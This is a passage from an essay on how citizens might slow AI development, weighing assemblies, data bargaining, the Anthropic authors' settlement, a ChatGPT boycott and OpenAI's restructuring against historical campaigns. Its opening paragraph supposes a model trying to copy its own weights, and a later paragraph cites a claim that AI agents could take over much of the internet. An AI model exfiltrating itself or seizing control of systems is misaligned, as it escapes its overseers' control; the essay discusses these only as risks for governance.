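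Time is another difficulty. An advocate of a global assembly conceded in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that there may not be enough time to organise one. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a division of work that would help. Assemblies would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, experts would diagnose the incident itself, and assemblies would later review whether the officials had acted properly. For example, an assembly could authorise officials to halt training if a model tried to copy its own weights, so that they could act within hours.

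### Data bargaining and the authors' settlement

One person's data is worth little on its own, partly because a developer can find similar material elsewhere. Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion less without the work of a million writers, but only $50 less if one of them withdrew. A writer who bargains alone can get at most $50. If all million bargain together, they can get up to $1,000 each. But if half of them sell separately, the developer may have nearly everything it needs.

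This is one reason Vincent and colleagues proposed collective bargaining. They think the most basic obstacle may be legal. Writers who agree on a price could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that such bargaining is allowed. Writers would also need better ways to estimate what their data adds to a model, so that they could judge an offer. And they would have to stop developers from getting the same material without negotiating.

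Bargaining could make AI safer if the organisations holding the data negotiated limits on its use, or kept some of it private so that auditors could test models on data not used to train them. But Vincent and colleagues expect bargaining to make AI more capable too, because people produce better data when they share in the gains. Their proposal is not meant to slow training, though it could do so if data holders refused to sell.

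Authors have won money by acting together in court. Three of them sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission or payment, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He then let the three sue on behalf of other authors and publishers.

US law allows damages of at least $750 for each work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. With about 500,000 books in the case, Anthropic could have owed between $375 million and $75 billion, far more than a single author could have sued for. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

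The settlement did not make Anthropic withdraw or retrain a model, and the company had announced $13 billion in new investment the same week. It also gave authors little control over later training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a copy of a book, scan it and train on it, so withholding permission may be worth little more than the book's price. Other judges may disagree with him about fair use, but Meta won a similar case that June after the authors failed to show that its models had harmed the market for their books.

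### The boycott of ChatGPT

Consumers can stop using a chatbot more easily than writers can withdraw a book. A campaign called QuitGPT began in early 2026 and grew quickly after OpenAI agreed in late February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had refused the same deal on ethical grounds.

On 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower figures in International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). This percentage doesn't show how many people left. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day and another 5% the next. Downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% on the 28th.

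These effects were measured, but only over a few days. ChatGPT was already losing market share before the Pentagon deal, according to *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026), published on 5 February. Later losses could therefore have happened without the boycott.

The campaign's own figures are much weaker evidence. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported the campaign's claim that 2.5 million people had taken part, but that count included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

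Paying customers matter more. *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reported an earlier claim that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel subscriptions costing $20 a month, but noted that nobody had independently verified it. If all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, about a ninth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT* suggested that free users might save OpenAI money by leaving, since answering their questions uses computing power, but pointed out that losing users could also worry investors.

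The boycott's great advantage was that its supporters could easily switch from ChatGPT to Claude, a close substitute. But their money went to another frontier developer, so the boycott could punish OpenAI for a military contract without reducing the total spent on training. Customers could press for slower development only by rewarding a company that slowed down or by using less AI altogether.

### What attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

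OpenAI's restructuring gave the public a stronger position because the company needed legal permission. It began as a charity, and state attorneys general are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its non-profit's control of its business. Dozens of non-profits and a group of former employees asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to intervene.

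Both officials are elected, and either could have gone to court, which might have delayed the restructuring. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, an investment of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese company SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control.

Besides giving the safety committee authority to halt a release, the final terms that October require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, which makes it harder for the company to remove him. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to how it is governed.

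These are the strongest safety terms that public officials have obtained from a frontier developer by bargaining, though they apply to releases and do not limit how soon OpenAI trains its next model. The attorneys general can still enforce these terms but could not easily demand more now that OpenAI has the permission it needed. Anthropic and Google were never charities, so the attorneys general have no comparable permission to withhold from them.

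## Historical comparisons: when the public slowed a technology

OpenAI made concessions to two attorneys general because it needed their permission to restructure. Similarly, public opposition slowed older technologies most when an official who answered to voters could refuse permission, or when companies could give way without losing much. Opposition usually changed where or how people used a technology instead of ending its use, and it was rarely the only cause.

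| Case | What people threatened or withheld | Who had to yield | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Damage to machines | Textile employers and Parliament | Some pay rises, but mechanisation continued | Months |
| Test ban, 1963 | Political support | American, Soviet and British governments | Their tests moved underground | 9 years from a fallout accident |
| Nuclear power, United States | Local cooperation and votes | Utilities and regulators | Utilities stopped ordering reactors but kept most existing ones | About a decade |
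| Nuclear power, Germany | Sites and votes | Governments and utilities | All reactors closed | 48 years from the first big site occupation |
| Genetically modified crops, Europe | Custom and national approval | Supermarkets and the EU | Farmers grew very few, but imports continued | Under 3 years |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | Votes | President Reagan and Congress | No freeze, but a later treaty on some missiles | 7 years |

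### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines. In Nottinghamshire they wrecked the stocking frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. Unions were illegal and few workers could vote. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Some Nottinghamshire employers did raise pay.

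The state sided with the manufacturers. It sent about 12,000 soldiers, made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Parliament had already repealed old laws on the woollen trade in 1809, so no official could refuse permission for the new machines. War and expensive food had made the workers desperate, and a recovery in trade may have calmed them as much as the soldiers did.

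Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 did better. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was so cheap in the rural south that many farmers gained little from using them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that workers affected by AI may be better placed to organise than those displaced by earlier technologies, because many are highly skilled professionals. But croppers were also highly skilled and well paid, and their skill gave them leverage only until machines could do the same work.

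### The campaign against nuclear tests

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Scientists also found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. *Political Fallout* argues that fallout became an unacceptable hazard through a worldwide struggle over uncertain science and how much harm people should tolerate. Governments often suppressed what they knew, according to New Books Network's *Toshihiro Higuchi, "Political Fallout"*.

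Women Strike for Peace, an American group, picketed and lobbied under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison". It sent 50 women to disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. British marches drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. The campaigners could not withhold anything a bomb test required, so they could only make testing risky for politicians who wanted support at home and abroad.

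The three nuclear powers suspended tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961 and the United States followed. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy had both been under pressure to end the moratorium. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

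Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, mainly credited Women Strike for Peace, the campaign group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling with pushing the president towards the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, credited "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. History News Network cites both men, who had less reason than the campaigners to exaggerate the movement's influence.

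The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also gave the talks new impetus, as the historian Wittner notes in *Looking Back*. Norman Cousins, a private citizen, added to it by winning the Soviet leader's trust and persuading Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. Few citizens have that kind of access, so his success is poor evidence about what a mass movement can do.

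It is unclear how popular the treaty was. Waging Nonviolence (2013) reported that 80% of the American public had opposed it in August, but the historian Paul Boyer wrote in *From Activism to Apathy* that it had won enthusiastic public support by the time the Senate approved it in September. Such a large swing within weeks would be surprising, so the 80% figure deserves caution.

The treaty did not ban underground tests, so it did not need the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Once fallout was no longer a major worry, public pressure faded, and Boyer found that it stayed low until the late 1970s. The public had removed the harm it could see, but the arms race continued. AI companies could similarly fix the faults that users notice and still train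 more dangerous models.

### Nuclear power

American utilities needed a licence for each reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they also needed evacuation plans, which normally depended on local governments. Suffolk County, on Long Island, declared in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham reactor, and it refused to take part in planning. In 1989 the utility agreed to close the reactor, which had cost about $6 billion, many times its original estimate, and had never operated commercially.

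Shoreham is strong evidence that a local government can stop a finished project, but the industry was already in trouble. Utilities had started cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. Opposition and cost are hard to separate because delay is expensive. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10%, a lawsuit that delays opening by a year adds $200 million in interest.

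In West Germany, thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built it. Utilities built other reactors, but opponents of nuclear power helped found the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998. That government negotiated a gradual phase-out with the utilities. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed her decision within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

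The Fukushima disaster in Japan could lead Germany to abandon nuclear power because a political party and a large movement had spent decades preparing the alternative. Germany also had coal, gas and growing renewable power. The government later agreed to compensate the utilities with about €2.4 billion, which shows that a state can buy out commercial opposition if the stakes are small enough.

### Genetically modified crops

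Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Nobody had shown that eating the crops harmed people. But the first shipments arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected humans, and many people no longer trusted official assurances about food.

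Shoppers could easily choose alternatives to genetically modified (GM) food, and supermarkets could switch to conventional ingredients at little cost. Major British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own products in 1998. GM crops also needed approval from European governments, several of which had Green ministers. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block new approvals, and together they had enough votes to do so under EU rules. The EU approved no new GM crops or foods that needed the governments' approval between late 1998 and 2004.

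By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The industry had tried to overcome public opposition in Europe. Monsanto, the leading seed company, spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998. But it could still sell seed to American farmers, and Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed. Public opposition therefore stopped most cultivation in Europe but not development elsewhere.

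### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal is the closest precedent for a joint pause in AI training, because the rivals would have stopped together while keeping the weapons they already had.

Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters in eight of the nine states that held referendums that November supported a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 but approved money for the new MX missile later that month. The Senate rejected the freeze. American missiles began arriving in Europe that November, and Reagan was re-elected a year later, winning 49 states.

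Reagan took a more conciliatory tone from January 1984, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-based missiles. The freeze movement probably gave Reagan a reason to negotiate, but he also personally disliked nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race. Politicians could endorse the freeze without giving up any missiles, and most voters did not punish Reagan for opposing it. Large majorities for AI regulation may likewise give citizens little power.

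### How AI fits the conditions for success

Visible harm helps the public slow a technology because it makes people who had ignored the technology pay attention. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by a member of the research group Social Change Lab in 2025, said that AI had not yet had a trigger event comparable to the Chernobyl disaster. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face came closer, but it did not contaminate children's milk as Chernobyl did. The European campaign against GM crops suggests that distrust can spread from one scandal to another even without proven harm. A scare about a chatbot might therefore create demand for rules on training, though officials could satisfy most people by regulating only chatbots.

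Reactors and GM crops needed approval before anyone could use them, whereas an American developer does not need a licence to train a frontier model. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes two cases that illustrate the difference. In Peculiar, Missouri, the Board of Aldermen stopped a data-centre project in October 2024 by removing data centres from the town's permitted land uses. In 2023, thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The letter started a global debate, but no official was responsible for granting or refusing its request.

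Citizens who want to slow AI are better placed in one respect, because experts and officials are divided over it. Pauling could challenge the government's scientists on fallout, and Green ministers could oppose GM crops from inside government. The Luddites had hardly any such allies. Many employees of AI companies signed the letter about pacing AI, and both parties in Congress have members who want officials to be able to stop a model. Disagreement can also help the companies, since a minister who hears that some experts expect catastrophe and others expect cures may put off acting.

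Supermarkets could drop GM soya because their customers didn't mind conventional soya, and the nuclear powers could accept a ban on atmospheric tests because they could still test underground. Whether AI has a similar substitute depends on who needs it. Customers could keep using today's models if developers delayed the next ones, so a pause in training would take less away from them than a ban on AI would. But an older model is a poor substitute for a developer or government trying to stay ahead of a rival.

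The commercial stakes are much less favourable to the public for AI. Worldwide sales of GM seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999, while Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power. The figures measure different things, but compensating AI companies for a long halt would cost a government more than Germany paid its utilities. High stakes can also make a company vulnerable to delay, as they did Shoreham's owner.

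### Where the comparisons break down

International competition is the most serious difference between AI and GM crops or nuclear power. Europe could reject GM crops without worrying that American maize would threaten its security. Officials who expect AI to determine military power will resist giving up a lead, and in some models of a technology race, one competitor's restraint only helps another.

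The 1963 test ban is a partial answer, since it restrained rivals in a far more dangerous contest. It held even though China and France kept testing in the atmosphere. But other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. AI training is more like an underground test, because outsiders may know that a data centre is running without knowing what it is doing. Inspectors would need access to chips, records or staff, and the 1963 negotiators had avoided inspections.

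An agreement would also have to look fair. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear materials, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that rivals cannot be expected to accept a proposal that locks in one country's advantage. The same objection would apply to an AI pause that began just after an American company had taken the lead. The review also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's more hopeful point that even failed radical proposals can widen the range of ideas governments consider.

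Progress in AI is also much faster. The campaign against nuclear tests took nine years. In that time, a developer releasing a new model every six months would release 18. The European campaign against GM crops was quick enough to matter on that timescale, but it relied on an existing approval system and on activist groups that had worked on the subject since the 1980s. If Amodei was right that AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, a movement that began after the first disaster would probably be too late.

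A utility can shut down a nuclear reactor, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public. Opponents of AI therefore gain more from a requirement for permission before release, and in some cases before training, than from the power to ban a model later.

### The 3.5% claim

Campaigners often say that a movement succeeds once 3.5% of the population joins it. In the United States that is about 12 million people. The figure comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win territorial independence. Every campaign in the data whose largest event involved at least 3.5% of the population succeeded.

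Chenoweth (2024) warns in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that the rule describes past movements and does not guarantee future success. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (Krugman, 2025), Chenoweth describes another exception, an armed rebellion in Brunei in the 1960s that involved about 4% of the population. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful foreign allies.

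Movements don't need to reach the threshold to succeed, either. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never did, according to Chenoweth's own paper, although Harvard Kennedy School describes the rule as an observation that most successful movements mobilised at least 3.5% of the population. Those that did had usually spent years building organisations and winning over people in the government, so their turnout was partly a result of strength they already had. Commons Library quotes Chenoweth's warning that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once campaigners deliberately aim for 3.5%.

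Regime change is a poor match for AI policy. A dictator falls when soldiers, officials and business leaders stop cooperating, but an AI company can keep training while millions of people march, provided that its staff, investors and suppliers still cooperate and the law allows it. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) makes a similar objection to the climate group Extinction Rebellion, which used the rule to justify mass disruption in democratic capitals. The data behind the rule also left out causes such as civil rights and women's suffrage because their success is harder to define (PBS, 2023). Success would also be hard to define if Congress passed a weakened law on AI testing.

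Chenoweth told Krugman that even one day of widespread protest can modestly change opinion, policy and turnout, which could decide a close election. David Meyer, a sociologist who has written a history of the freeze movement, argued in Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) that what people do in the days after a demonstration matters more than how many attended it.

Activists can also mistake attention for success. Matthews cites Soule's 1999 finding that American colleges where students built replica shantytowns to protest apartheid were slower to sell their South African investments than other colleges. Students may have used the tactic more at colleges that were already reluctant to sell, so it may not have caused the delay. But the tactic spread because it was dramatic and attracted the press, before anyone had checked whether it worked.

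### Limits of the method

A handful of cases is too few to separate the effects of the conditions. Germany had a strong Green party, affordable alternatives and a foreign disaster at about the same time, so nobody can tell from Germany alone which was essential. Historians also disagree about individual causes, and participants remember events in ways that flatter them.

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember a campaign partly for how it ended. Suppose 80 of 100 campaigns could point to a visible harm, and 8 of those 80 succeeded, along with 2 of the other 20. Campaigns then succeeded 10% of the time with or without a visible harm, but a historian who studied only the ten successes would find visible harm in eight of them and might call it a condition for success. Including the Luddites and the freeze reduces this bias but does not remove it, since both are also famous.

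The bias could also run the other way. If opposition persuades investors to abandon a technology early, people may later assume that it was never practical and forget the campaign. A better test would start with a list of technologies that people opposed, chosen regardless of outcome, and compare how often opponents succeeded with and without each condition. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as success, since the test ban could be considered a success on fallout or a failure on the arms race.
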